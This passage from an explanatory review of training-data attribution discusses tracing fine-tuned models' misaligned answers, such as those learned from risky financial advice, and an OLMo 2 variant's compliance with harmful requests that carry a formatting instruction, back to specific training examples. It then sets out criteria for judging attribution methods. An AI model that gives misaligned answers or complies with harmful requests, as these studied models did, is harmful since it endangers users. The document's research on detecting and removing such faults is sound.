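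The scores may not have been at fault. The same habits appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect the model had already learned these habits as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning of this kind brings them out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and a list of the top five would be misleading even if a method had ranked them accurately. Unlike a developer who retrained the model, a user who saw only the list would not find this out.

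To test their methods on a fault with a known source, researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this rate to 13.9%, and removing the half with the highest EK-FAC influence scores lowered it to 12.2%. When a language model read the examples and chose which half to remove, the rate fell to zero.

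The two results are compatible because all of the career advice was bad, while only half of the financial mixture was, and a reader can easily separate bad financial advice from harmless conversation. Influence scores seem to have helped more when the examples all looked bad and the differences that mattered were hard to see. That is useful for choosing data, but it is a problem for an explanation that relies on a person seeing what the examples have in common.

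In April 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It examined a version of OLMo 2 that had begun to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The last stage of the model's training had used 378,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, in the model's internal representation, resembled the change in its behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

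Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful responses by 63%, and retraining with their labels swapped reduced them by 78%. The removal result is better evidence that these pairs caused the harmful responses, because swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse. The ranking method is a similarity search, not an influence function. It beat a gradient-based influence method at 30,000 removals, but not at the smallest number tested. It cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read the pairs.

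Other researchers also had to alter the standard scores before using them. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) reports that tracing unsafe outputs directly to training data is often ineffective. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), the source of the toxicity experiment with penalised tokens, subtracts each token's influence on harmless text.

### The case for judging attribution by pretraining decisions

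In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues argued that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose pretraining data. A ranking of documents is useful mainly for the run that produced it. If attribution helps a developer find a property that makes documents valuable, the developer can select new documents with that property without computing influence again. They therefore see explanation as the distinctive value of attribution, since methods that need less compute can already rank documents.

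Developers want to compare attribution with simpler methods using the same total computation, including the computation used to discover the property. Suppose a developer has enough computation to train on 100 billion tokens. If attribution uses a fifth of it, enough remains for 80 billion tokens, while a simple classifier might leave enough for 99 billion. The data chosen using attribution must then be good enough to make up for 19 billion fewer tokens. The comparison should also use documents that weren't used to discover the property, and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks.

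Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated change to the data | Whether the same data will help in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the examples and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern |
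| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the training data will have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internals | Which data to choose next |

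An influence-based explanation usually answers the question in the first row and leaves the reader to guess at the second. A document that taught a model a skill may be redundant once the model has that skill, so a faithful explanation of past influence can be a poor guide to what to train on next.

The proposal is a sensible test of usefulness, but it doesn't test faithfulness, as stated in the fourth row, because a developer might improve a model for the wrong reason. It is so far only an argument, since Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments. They say their position fails if criteria derived from attribution do not beat simpler selection methods on new documents at equal total cost.

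None of the cases above meets that standard. Paulo and colleagues found scores that worked but no property that worked as well. Goodfire found a property that people could recognise, but used a method that takes less compute than influence. The toxicity experiment comes closest, because token choices from a small model also worked for larger ones, but those larger models trained on the same collection of text. Matlin and colleagues also note that nobody has compared the result with a low-compute token classifier while counting the compute needed for the influence scores.
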